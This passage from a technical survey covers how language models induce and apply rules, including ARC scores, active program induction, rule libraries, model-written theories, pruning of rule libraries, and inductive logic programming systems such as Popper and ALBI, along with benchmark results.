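The collapse on MiniSCAN is partly due to the strict scoring. Accuracy on individual examples fell from 93.3% to 67.6%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 67.6% of the time would get all ten held-out examples right in 2% of tasks. But GPT-4 made mistakes on about a third of the examples while following rules it had written, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help.

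GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may follow such rules more reliably. But running a rule as a program still makes errors easier to trace, because it restores the fixed procedure from rule to conclusion that the proofs of the 1980s had. If an interpreter gives a wrong answer, the fault lies in the rule or its translation into code, and someone can correct it. If a language model applies the rule and gives a wrong answer, the rule may be fine and the model may have misapplied it.

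The loop did not always lead to better rules. On MiniSCAN, one guess solved 46% of tasks and revising a single guess over three rounds solved 95%, but choosing among five guesses in each round solved only 85%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that picking the rule with the best score on the seen examples favours rules that fit those examples too closely. They also noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a failed rule instead of starting over. For example, it changed a rule that removed the value 2 from a list to one that removed 6 if the list contained it and 2 otherwise. Errors in the examples also reduced accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues altered one or two numbers in the outputs of two of the eight examples, the accuracy of GPT-4's first guess on List Functions fell from 42.4% to 23.6%.

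Refined rules were also less accurate than direct answers on individual MiniARC grids, with 18.7% correct compared with 33.1%. Qiu and colleagues think some of these puzzles depend on matching patterns that are hard to put into a rule.

### ARC scores in late 2026

These ARC scores are now of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on the 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with 98.5% in November 2026, according to AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the benchmark's private puzzles. Wang and colleagues used 100 puzzles from the public training set, so their results aren't directly comparable with the model's or the two people's scores.

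ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor, although at least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles. In late 2025, the best entry in the yearly competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, and the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, scored 37.6%. A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

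ARC counts only correct output grids, so these scores don't show whether a system wrote a program. In 2025, ARC Prize gave paper awards both to work that writes programs and to work that doesn't. SOAR, which has a language model search for programs and then trains it on its own searches, reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Tiny Recursive Model, a small neural network that refines its answer without writing a program, reached about 45%. Faisal attributes the gains of 2026 to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe either approach.

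If direct answers can score this high, accuracy on such puzzles is no longer a strong reason to write a program. A better reason is that the program can be useful beyond the puzzle. When Qiu and colleagues moved to longer lists and larger grids, rules mostly lost less accuracy than direct answers did. Some of the programs in Singhal and colleagues' more recent experiments also worked on longer inputs. ARC's rankings don't show whether programs keep this advantage over direct answers from the models of late 2026, and the question remains open. Even without that advantage, a program states a rule that people can inspect, unlike a direct answer, and it takes very little computation to run on thousands more inputs.

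### Why many programs fit the same examples

Suppose the only example of a rule is that the list [3, 8, 5] gives 3. The rule might be to return the first item, the smallest item, the number of items, or 3 for every list. More examples eliminate some of these programs but never all the wrong ones, because for any program that fits, someone can write another that differs only on one list that isn't among the examples. Any finite set of examples therefore fits infinitely many programs, as Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*.

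This rarely mattered in Wang and colleagues' tests, where they found only one task in which a program reproduced all the example outputs and then failed on the new input. At least for ARC, this is probably because the answer is a whole grid, and a wrong program will seldom get every cell right by accident. An example that only records whether a stack was safe is a much weaker test, because a wrong rule has a good chance of giving the right answer.

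Chan and Cotterell deal with the ambiguity by preferring programs to which a language model assigns high probability and by choosing further examples that will distinguish between the remaining candidates.

### Choosing the most informative input

The preference comes from a prior in which Chan and Cotterell weight each program by the probability that the language model would write it, given a prompt containing the initial examples. Suppose the four candidates for the list rule have the weights below, and a user who knows the right answers could be asked about either of two further lists.

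| Program | Weight | Output for [4, 9, 6] | Output for [6, 2, 9, 8] |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Smallest item | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Number of items | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Always 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The answer for [4, 9, 6] would leave two candidates, whereas the answer for [6, 2, 9, 8] would leave only one. To measure this difference, let p(y) be the total weight of the programs that predict output y. The expected information from asking about an input is then:

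```
expected information = sum over y of p(y) × log2(1 / p(y))
```

The unit is the bit, the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Asking about [4, 9, 6] would yield 0.88 bits on average and asking about [6, 2, 9, 8] would yield 1.85, so the method asks about the second list.

With real programs nobody can list all the candidates, so the algorithm works with samples:

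1. It draws 64 inputs of the kind on which the program is supposed to work. In the experiments, a language model generated them.
2. It samples 64 programs from the language model, discards those that contradict the known examples, and runs the rest on the 64 inputs. Programs that give the same output on every input form a group, and the algorithm treats them as equivalent.
3. It calculates the weight of each group. At the start, this is the group's share of the remaining programs.
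4. If one group has more than half the weight, the algorithm returns a program from it. Otherwise it picks the most informative of the 64 inputs and asks for the correct output.
5. It discards the programs that the answer contradicts and goes back to step 3. If too few programs remain, it first samples new ones with the answers in the prompt, and adjusts their weights to keep them in line with the original prior.

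Someone has to supply the correct outputs. A person who wants to reformat a column of names can do this easily, since they know what each name should look like. Finding the correct outputs for a rule about which stacks are safe might take an experiment.

### What the guarantees assume

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the group that contains the correct program starts with weight w, which is at most one half, and every answer provides at least γ bits, even when it is the most likely one. The correct group survives each answer while others drop out, so its weight grows by a factor of at least 2^γ each time. The algorithm stops when a group passes one half, which limits the number of questions T:

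```
T ≤ floor( (1/γ) × log2(1 / (2w)) ) + 1
```

With a starting weight of 1/64 and one bit per answer, the algorithm needs at most 6 questions.

They also prove that the algorithm returns the wrong group exactly when some group that started with more weight than the correct one also fits every answer received. If "first item" had a weight of 0.6 in the list example, the algorithm would stop before asking any questions, and a user who wanted the smallest item would get the wrong program. If correct programs occurred as often as the prior implies, a group's final weight would be the probability that it is the right one. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the language model's probabilities match the programs that people want.

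If the algorithm returns the correct group, the previous section's bound for weighted hypotheses limits the program's error on new inputs of the same kind.

The theorems about stopping and correctness assume exact weights over all possible programs, but the algorithm estimates these weights from 64 samples, which may not include a correct program. The theorems also assume that the user's answers are always right, that the programs are deterministic, and that the prior gives the correct program some weight.

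### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions that a system has to reconstruct from inputs and outputs. The functions range from beginner exercises to competition problems. Each run may use 30 examples, including those it starts with. For comparison, they used the benchmark's own agent, a language model that chooses its inputs freely and decides for itself when to stop. The agent could also submit two candidates for checking and receive a counterexample if one was wrong, which the algorithm could not. These are the results when both start with one example:

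| Model | Correct, agent | Correct, algorithm | Examples used, agent | Examples used, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The algorithm did better with five of the six models and worse with Ministral. The largest gain, 22 percentage points, came with Olmo 3 when both methods started with ten examples. The highest accuracy was 41.5%, for Qwen2.5 32B, also with ten examples. All six models are small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones would presumably propose correct programs more often.

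Most programs the algorithm returned were wrong. With Olmo 3 and one starting example, 63% of all runs returned a wrong program and 24% a correct one, and wrong programs outnumbered correct ones for every other model too. If the weights were accurate, most of these programs should have been right, because the algorithm stops only when a group has more than half the weight. Chan and Cotterell confirmed that the models' priors are overconfident by showing that the group with the most initial weight was correct far less often than its weight implied. Runs that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average, including the starting one. Depending on the model, between 13% and 49% of runs ended because no sampled program fitted the answers.

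Asking questions improved accuracy. Chan and Cotterell compared the algorithm with a version that asked none. This version sampled 112 programs, kept those that fitted the starting example, and returned one from the largest group. With Qwen2.5 32B, it got 22.4% right, while the algorithm got 34.2%. The choice of questions mattered less. Choosing inputs at random took about one more example per run, and no method of choosing them changed a model's accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points. Sampling more programs made a larger difference, and accuracy was still rising at 256 programs, the most they tried.

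The setup gave the algorithm an advantage, because the 64 inputs came from a language model that had seen ten examples, even when the algorithm started with one. Generating the inputs from only the one visible example lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B from 34.2% to 28.0%, which was still above the agent's. The other models' results changed by 2 percentage points or less.

CodeARC's test is also stricter than ARC's. An ARC program only has to produce the right grid for the new input. In Chan and Cotterell's experiments, a testing tool called MOKAV searched for any input on which the returned program and the hidden function give different outputs. A program can match the hidden function on all 64 inputs and still fail if MOKAV finds a rare case they don't cover.

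## Building a library of rules that the model then applies

A program that solves one ARC puzzle usually doesn't help with the next. In other subjects, the same small rules apply to many questions, so a model could write them down once and reuse them. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue et al., 2023) presents a method of this kind called Hypotheses-to-Theories. In an induction stage, a language model answers training questions while the system collects the rules the model uses into a library. In a deduction stage, the model answers new questions with the library in its prompt. The rules stay in plain words, and the model itself applies them.

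Zhu and colleagues wanted a library because false rules caused most of the errors when a model reasoned step by step without one. These rules accounted for 65% of the errors on family relationships and 81% of those on addition in base 16.

### Counting right answers

In one question, the model gets a chain of relations from Alan to Anthony (daughter, uncle, son) and has to work out what Anthony is to Alan. It shortens the chain one step at a time and outputs a rule at each step. A daughter's uncle is a brother, and a brother's son is a nephew, so Anthony is Alan's nephew.

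The training data contain the right answers but no rules. For each rule r that the model states, the system therefore counts the training questions in which r occurs, n(r), and how many of those the model answered correctly, c(r). It then applies two thresholds:

```
keep rule r if  n(r) ≥ k  and  c(r) / n(r) ≥ p
```

The first threshold, k, is the minimum coverage, and the second, p, is the minimum confidence. Zhu and colleagues tried several values for each and chose k = 2 and p = 0.7 for GPT-4 on family relationships.

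Suppose the model uses "a brother's son is a nephew" in 40 questions and gets 34 right. The rule's confidence is 34/40, or 0.85, so the rule enters the library. Another step may have caused the six wrong answers, so they don't show that the rule is false.

### How a false rule gets into the library

Correct answers are equally ambiguous evidence about the rules, because a false rule can still lead to a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues assume that when the answer is correct, all the rules behind it are very likely correct. But given the chain sister, father, mother, the model might state that a sister's father is an uncle, which is false, and then that an uncle's mother is a grandmother, which is true. Because the final answer, grandmother, is correct, the system counts it in favour of both rules.

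If the false rule occurs in ten questions and eight of them happen to continue with "mother", its confidence is 0.8 and it passes. It will then cause errors in other chains, such as sister, father, son, where it leads to "cousin" instead of the correct answer, "brother".

Short questions help expose such rules because a question with only two relations takes one step, so its answer tests a single rule. Five questions that ask directly about a sister's father would lower the false rule's confidence to 8/15, or 0.53, and the filter would reject it. Zhu and colleagues trained on chains of two or three relations, which probably kept this problem small, but longer training chains would make it worse.

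The low coverage threshold is another weakness, because a rule that occurs only twice passes if both answers are right. If a false rule accompanies a right answer 30% of the time, it has a 9% chance of entering the library with two occurrences. Some family rules also have no single correct conclusion, since a grandmother's daughter can be a mother or an aunt.

A system that can test one rule at a time can assign credit more precisely. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a system that designs robots and keeps a library of design rules. When a new design targets a particular rule, the system adds the resulting gain to only that rule's running average. It also keeps rules about what fails, which often carry over to new designs as well as rules about what works do.

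### Family relationships and unusual number bases

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family trees, and on addition in bases 16, 11 and 9. The baseline in the table is the same model reasoning step by step after seeing five worked examples. All the figures date from 2023.

| Task | Model | No library | Own library | GPT-4's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | GPT-3.5 | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
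| Family relationships | GPT-4 | 50.6% | 64.3% | (same) |
| Addition | GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Addition | GPT-4 | 57.4% | 78.4% | (same) |

The test questions were harder than the training questions: family questions had up to ten relations instead of three, and additions had up to four digits instead of two. EdgeTransformer, a neural network trained for such family questions, scored 71.8%, still better than GPT-4 with its library. In base 10, GPT-4 got 99.1% of additions right without any library, so its trouble with the other bases came from unfamiliar rules, not the procedure of adding.

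The rules learned from bare chains of relations also raised GPT-4's accuracy on short stories about the same kinds of families, from 48.7% to 59.1%. GPT-3.5 hardly improved, because most of its errors on the stories had other causes.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the content of the rules mattered by replacing the rules' conclusions with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.9% on family relationships and 23.7% on addition, far below its accuracy with no library.

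### Why using the library is not a proof

In the deduction stage, the prompt asks the model to "try to use the provided knowledge whenever possible" and not to invent any unless necessary. The model can still skip a rule, pick the wrong one, or override it, so its steps may not all follow from stated rules as they would in a proof.

In the addition test, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate with GPT-4's library than with its own, even though GPT-4's library had better rules for the unusual bases. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's strong tendency to fall back on decimal arithmetic instead of following the rules. When they used a separate prompt to look up each rule, GPT-4's library raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 20.5% to 32.2%.

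Even GPT-4 had trouble picking the right rule from a long, unsorted library, though it usually succeeded when choosing from ten rules or fewer. Zhu and colleagues therefore sorted the rules by hand into nested groups and had the model name the groups before the rule. For a daughter's uncle, it writes the label "daughter", then "uncle", then the rule.

Overriding a rule can also help. When the library's rules had random conclusions, GPT-4 still got nearly a quarter of the additions right, presumably by ignoring some of the rules. A program that applied them mechanically would have got almost every addition wrong. A right answer is therefore not evidence that the model followed the library. A solver would always apply the rules as written, but it can only use rules in a formal language.

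The library restores one advantage of a written domain theory, because people can check its rules line by line. Zhu and colleagues give "5 + A = E" as an example of a learned rule for base 16. A stands for ten, so the sum is fifteen, which is F. Either the example contains a slip or the library contained a false rule, and any reader who knows base 16 can spot the error.

### How much a written theory helps

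Rules for kinship and addition each cover one step, while a fuller theory explains how to solve a whole class of problems. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (Gao and Bi, 2026) measured how much such a theory helps a language model.

One of their problem sets is about coin tosses, including the average number of tosses until a given pattern appears. A method by the mathematician John Conway gives this average for a fair coin in one line. It adds up 2 to the power of each length at which the start of the pattern matches its end, counting the whole pattern as a match. The pattern HTH matches itself at lengths 1 and 3, so it takes 2 + 8 = 10 tosses on average. HTT matches only at length 3, so it takes 8. Without the method, one has to set up and solve a system of equations.

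Gao and Bi tested models from Alibaba's Qwen series on these problems with and without a written account of the theory. They padded the prompts to equal length so that extra text alone could not explain a difference in results. They also limited how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model could write per attempt.

| Model and limit | Correct without theory | Correct with theory | Median tokens in correct solutions |
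|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 12,000 tokens | 37% | 83% | 10,200 without, 6,300 with |
| Qwen3-14B, 32,000 tokens | 65% | 91% | 12,600 without, 6,400 with |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 64,000 tokens | 88% | 95% | 21,100 without, 22,000 with |

At the lowest limit, neither an unrelated theory nor worked solutions that used Conway's method made any real difference. The theory helped less with larger models and higher limits. On another problem set, Qwen3.6-27B finished 58% of its attempts without the theory and 99% with it, and nearly all finished answers were correct either way. Like the rules in explanation-based learning, the theory in these tests was mostly a shortcut to answers that the model could have reached without it.

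### Theories that models wrote themselves

Gao and Bi also had models write theories from solved training problems, and scored each theory by how much of the correct theory's benefit it recovered:

```
R = (accuracy with written theory − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with correct theory − accuracy with none)
```

A model that "discovers" Conway's method may simply remember it. Gao and Bi therefore invented three random processes, proved an unpublished theorem about each, and confirmed that the models could not state these theorems beforehand. The model writing the theory saw 30 solved problems and could run Python. In an early version, models wrote their theories without running any code, and the results were guesses. After that, Gao and Bi accepted a theory only if the model had run code at least three times. The larger of the two models they used, Qwen3-235B, wrote three theories for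 each process:

- The first process changes the colours on a ring of sites. The theorem gives a condition under which the long-run probability of an arrangement is a product of one weight per site. Two of the three theories contained the condition. Accuracy was 2% with no theory, 78% with the correct one, and 40%, 43% and 59% with the three written ones, which makes R about 0.60.
- In the second process, the weights belong to pairs of neighbours. Two theories had the right general form but lacked the condition needed to calculate the weights. R was 0.003.
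- The third process concerns colliding particles. Two theories were complete and raised accuracy from 37% to 99% or more. The other contained a wrong formula and lowered it to 1%. R was 0.48 on average, but a one-line hint to look for an invariant did about as well.

The wrong formula for the particles shows how much harm a model can do by following a false theory faithfully. Models also applied true theories to problems they don't cover. On test problems that violate the theorem's condition, Qwen3-14B still used the true theory in 22% of cases for the second process and 47% for the third.

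R is a data check because it depends on whether answers to held-out problems are right. It measures how useful a theory is to one particular model, not whether the theory is true. A true theory adds almost nothing if the model already knows it, as Gao and Bi found with a standard method for counting colourings. Reading the theories could not replace the test, since two language models that judged how closely the written theories matched the real theorems agreed on only 10 of 21.

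### Merging partial theories

For the coin problems, no model wrote a complete theory. One found the rule for which of two patterns appears first, and another found the rule for how long it takes for either to appear. The best single theory recovered 47% of the benefit. When Gao and Bi combined the correct parts by hand, the combined theory recovered 84%.

They then gave an earlier version of Qwen3-235B 12 of the written theories, along with the training problems, and asked it for one theory of the usual length. Its merged theories recovered 61% on average. Those from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, recovered 31%, and using the best theory for each type of problem recovered 28%. Merging therefore took more than selection, since the model had to work out which rules agreed with the solved problems. But Conway's method is published, so the merging model may have recalled some of it. Gao and Bi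 did not try merging on the invented processes.

Their other results also come from a narrow range of experiments. The few problem sets are all from probability and combinatorics, and the models that wrote and used the theories are all from the Qwen series. Each average covers only three theories per model and process, so a single bad theory changes it considerably. The theorems were new, but their proofs use textbook techniques that the models may have already learned.

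### When learned rules cost more than they save

Explanation-based learning ran into trouble with growing libraries in the 1980s, even though its rules came with proofs. Steven Minton studied the problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules about which options to try or reject during its search. Before using a rule, the program had to test whether its conditions held, and this took time even when they didn't. As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, put it, the cumulative benefits have to outweigh the cumulative costs of testing. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, *Explanation-Based Learning (EBL)*, give Minton's measure as a formula:

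```
utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost
```

Suppose a program takes 0.12 seconds to test whether a rule applies, the rule applies in 5% of tests, and it saves 2 seconds each time it applies. The rule's utility is 2 × 0.05 − 0.12, or −0.02 seconds per test, so the program is faster without the rule even though the rule is correct.

PRODIGY monitored its rules in use and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. In *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on the system, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, close to what hand-written rules achieved. Zito-Wolf also describes a credit-assignment problem much like the one in Hypotheses-to-Theories. The program can credit ineffective rules with some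 of the savings that good rules produced, so it may misjudge both.

Gratch and DeJong (1992) found in *COMPOSER* that this method could make the planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning. PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and did not account for how rules affect one another. A rule that rejects a useless branch of the search saves nothing if another rule has already rejected it.

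Their program, COMPOSER, records where each candidate rule would have applied and how much time it would have saved, without letting it affect the search. Once the evidence for one or more candidates reaches a chosen level of confidence (90% in the experiments), COMPOSER adopts the one with the highest utility. It then discards the statistics on the remaining candidates and starts again, because the new rule may have changed their value. In one of the three test domains it adopted no rules, which was better than using PRODIGY's own method, because that method had learned harmful rules there.

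### Pruning libraries for language models

A language model has to read every rule in its prompt, even though it does not match conditions in this sense, and irrelevant rules can mislead it. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, measured the effect of pruning such a library. They cite explanation-based learning as the template for their method, which produces rules that help a model use software tools. A language model compares a failed attempt with a correct one, explains the mistake, and removes the details specific to that case. There is no domain theory from which to prove the explanation, so each rule has to improve the result on the query it came from.

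The system then looks for a library that is short and still corrects many failures. If the library corrects c of n recorded failures, its cost is:

```
cost = α × total length of rules − [ c × ln(c/n) + (n − c) × ln(1 − c/n) ]
```

The number α sets the price of length. The system removes a rule, or makes it more general, whenever this lowers the cost. For instance, suppose the library corrects 90 of 100 failures and removing one rule would reduce this to 89. The second part of the cost would rise by about 2.1, so the rule stays unless its length costs more than that. A rule whose removal changes nothing goes. (The formula works as intended only while the library corrects more than half of the failures. Below that point, losing a correction lowers the cost.)

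With Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, pruning gave these results on two sets of tool-use tasks:

| Tasks | Rules before and after | Accuracy with no rules | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop | 72, 67 | 26.5% | 27.6% | 31.1% |
| BFCL | 151, 121 | 50.1% | 54.8% | 56.6% |

On tasks with tools that had not appeared in training, pruning added about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The gains can't be attributed to the smaller number of rules alone, because the system also rewrote some rules in more general form at the same time.

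Larger libraries now consist of "skills", files of instructions that AI agents load when they need them. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that systems which prune, merge or repair their skills often beat systems that only add new ones, once the library contains enough irrelevant material. In one of its examples, an agent using a maintenance program called SkillOps completed 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 71.9% with the maintenance switched off. The survey makes an exception for very short runs, which end before the benefits of maintenance can outweigh the overhead. *SkillOps* (2026) adds that maintenance helps agents that rely heavily on retrieving skills, but can conflict with an agent's own attempts to repair its mistakes during a task.

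A system can retrieve rules instead of loading the whole library, but it then has to find the right ones. Zhu and colleagues put the entire library in the prompt and never needed more than about 500 rules. They left open what to do when a library no longer fits. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) compares two retrieval methods, one that ranks skills by similarity to the request and one that uses a graph of dependencies between skills. The graph did not improve retrieval, and the paper describes the problem as unsolved.

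## Combining language models with inductive logic programming

A language model can ignore the rules in its library or misapply them, whereas Prolog applies a logic program exactly as written. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning whose systems search for such programs, given examples and background knowledge. ILP is decades older than today's language models, but in several recent systems a language model does part of the search.

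An ILP task has four parts. The background knowledge B is a logic program that states what the learner already knows. The positive examples E+ are facts that the finished program should imply, and the negative examples E− are facts that it should not imply. The hypothesis space is the set of programs that the learner may consider. The learner has to find a hypothesis H in this space such that:

```
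B and H together imply e           for every e in E+
B and H together do not imply e    for every e in E−
```

Unlike the domain theory in explanation-based learning, the background knowledge B normally doesn't imply the positive examples by itself, so the hypothesis H has to supply the missing rules. Each positive example then follows from B and H, but H itself has no proof. The learner accepts H because it fits the examples, which is a check against data.

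### Learning from failures

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, describe an ILP system called Popper. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, because it makes progress by refuting hypotheses. Popper repeats three steps:

1. It generates a program that satisfies all the constraints collected so far. This step uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver lists the consistent sets of conclusions that some rules allow. Here, each such set describes one candidate program.
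2. It tests the program on the examples with Prolog.
3. If the program fails, it adds constraints that exclude the program and many related ones.

Suppose Popper has to learn what a grandparent is. The background knowledge says that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cat. The positive example is that Ann is a grandparent of Cat, and the negative example is that Bob is a grandparent of Cat. Here are three candidates:

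```
% X has a child and Z has a parent
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(W, Z).

% X is a parent of Z and Z has a child
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).

% X is a parent of a parent of Z
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The rule "X has a child and Z has a parent" correctly covers Ann and Cat, but it also covers Bob and Cat, so it is too general. Popper therefore excludes its generalizations, which would all cover Bob and Cat too. These include the rule with one of its conditions removed and any program that adds further rules to this one. The correct rule remains available because it is a specialization that requires X's child and Z's parent to be the same person.

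"X is a parent of Z and Z has a child" doesn't cover Ann and Cat, since Ann is not Cat's parent. It is too specific, so Popper excludes its specializations, such as versions with extra conditions. The rule covers no positive example at all, which allows Popper to exclude more. A larger program that contains it cannot be the smallest solution, because the program would work just as well without it. (This doesn't apply to programs whose rules depend on one another.)

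"X is a parent of a parent of Z" covers Ann and Cat but not Bob and Cat, so Popper can return it.

In practice, Popper tries shorter programs first, so it would never test the second candidate. It would already have tested the rule with only the condition "X is a parent of Z", found that it misses Ann and Cat, and excluded every version that adds conditions to it.

This pruning matters because hypothesis spaces grow quickly. For this small task, with one background relation, up to four variables and up to two conditions per rule, Cropper and Morel's formula gives 2,176 possible rules and about 2.4 million programs of one or two rules, although many of these programs differ only in variable names.

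### Fitting the examples and being the smallest

Popper guarantees that any program it returns fits the examples, meaning that it implies every positive example and no negative one. It also guarantees that the program is minimal, meaning that no smaller program in the hypothesis space fits, where size is the total number of conclusions and conditions. Popper can guarantee minimality because it finishes each size before moving to the next and its constraints never exclude a smallest solution. For the same reasons, it can establish that no program within the given limits fits.

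Both guarantees are relative to the examples, so neither shows that the program is right about new cases. In the grandparent task, a wrong rule of the same size as the correct one also fits:

```
% X has a grandchild
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, W).
```

According to this rule, Ann is everybody's grandparent, including Bob's. Adding "Ann is a grandparent of Bob" as another negative example would eliminate the rule, and so would turning on an optional Popper setting that requires every variable in the conclusion to appear in the conditions.

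If a language model replaces the exhaustive search, an accepted program is still guaranteed to fit the examples, because Prolog tests every program the model proposes. It is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest program that fits, because the model proposes only a handful and smaller ones may go untested. Popper could restore this guarantee by searching all the smaller programs, but the model was meant to make that search unnecessary.

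### A language model in place of Popper's generator

A language model can take over several parts of an ILP system. It can choose the vocabulary, meaning the relations in which B and H are written. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system by Yang, Wu and Yue in which several language-model agents build this vocabulary from written descriptions of the data. A model can also propose rules or invent new predicates, meaning relations missing from the original vocabulary.

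*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's cycle but replaces the ASP solver with a language model, which proposes the rules. The model receives the background knowledge, the examples and the permitted relations, and writes three candidate programs. Prolog tests them. If none fits, the model receives feedback on whether the best program was too general or too specific, along with some of the examples that program got wrong, and writes three more. If a candidate covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps its useful rules and prompts the model for new rules to cover the remaining positive examples.

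Popper's constraints make it impossible to generate an excluded program, but ALBI's are sentences in a prompt, so the model may still generate one. This wastes a round but doesn't affect the fit guarantee.

Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on 30 tasks from Popper's own collection, including list-processing programs, game rules and robot strategies. Popper and all three versions of ALBI solved every task:

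| System | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 seconds | not tested |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |
| ALBI with GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |

The last column comes from a second test, in which Benterki and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "parent" with labels such as "p1". The models needed more rounds but still solved all 30 tasks, so they weren't relying on the names alone. But they may have seen tasks with the same structure in training.

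The experiment could not have shown an advantage in accuracy, because Popper already solved every task. It also didn't include held-out examples or a version in which the model worked without Prolog. Popper was 4 to 20 times faster on average, even though one task took it 1,186 seconds, almost half its total time. The ALBI versions solved that task in one or two rounds, which suggests that a model is most useful where exhaustive search is slow.

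The systems also searched different sets of programs. ALBI's models used features of Prolog that the task descriptions don't list, such as a test for whether two things are different. In one puzzle, this test let ALBI find a two-rule program in 4 rounds, while Popper, which didn't have the test, took 26.

The task of learning the rules of Andersen's analysis, a method for working out what the pointers in a program can refer to, without negative examples shows why neither guarantee is enough. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules. Popper returned rules that fit because of coincidences in the data and that, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. GPT-5.4 Pro first wrote a correct rule, then made it incorrect in a final step that asks the model for a simpler program. The incorrect version still passed because there were no negative examples to rule it out.

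### Where models fail as rules become more complex

*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compared older language models with Popper on 105 artificial datasets, graded by how the rules depend on one another. In the simplest class, the rules form a chain in which each conclusion feeds the next rule. Other classes have branching dependencies or several alternative rules for the same conclusion. Each language model wrote a Prolog theory, received the theory's score and the examples the theory got wrong, and revised it over up to four rounds.

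The scores are F1 scores on separate test data. F1 combines the share of a theory's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and the best possible score is 1. On average, the larger models scored within about 0.25 of Popper. They had the most trouble with chains, the simplest class, which Popper solved consistently. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues conclude that keeping track of a long series of relations is harder for these models than handling complex dependencies.

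Errors in the data also lowered scores. On branching rules, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.75 to 0.22 when the rates of noise and missing data rose from 10% to 30%. The fit guarantee loses its value when examples are noisy, because a correct theory would contradict some of them. The study also included recursive rules, which refer back to their own conclusion, but the system deleted any that a model wrote before it scored the model's theory, so we can't tell from the results whether the models could write them.

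*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a newer benchmark that tests more recent models on richer rules. It gives a model several small "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects each, with a complete list of the objects' properties and relations, and labels some objects as belonging to an unknown concept. The model has to write a single logical formula that picks out exactly these objects in every world. These formulas can also make claims about all objects of a certain kind, whereas the conditions in the grandparent rules only require that some suitable person exists.

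The main version has 375 problems in bands of increasing difficulty. The table shows how often a model's formula fit all the labels:

| Model | Simple | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 75% | 43% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 71% | 39% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 89% | 29% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

From the easy band onwards, the concepts nest one quantifier ("for all" or "there is") inside another. The number of worlds also rises, from 4 in the simple band to 10 in the hard band, so more complex rules can't account for the whole decline.

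But a typical error suggests that the structure of the rules is part of the difficulty. When the concept is "everyone whom x supervises trusts a doctor", for example, a model will often replace "everyone" with "someone" and write something like "x supervises a doctor". In a version of the benchmark with some facts missing, GPT-5.2 found a reasonably short formula for 93% of the concepts that used only "there is", but for only 25% of those that mixed it with "for all".

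Batzoglou also ran searches without a language model, using a general-purpose solver called Z3 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. On the main version of the benchmark, a general search solved 48.8% of the problems, and a search designed around the benchmark's common types of concept solved 65.9%. The best language model, Grok 4, solved 50.7%. An ILP system called ILASP solved 15.7%, but it could not express "for all" in this setup.

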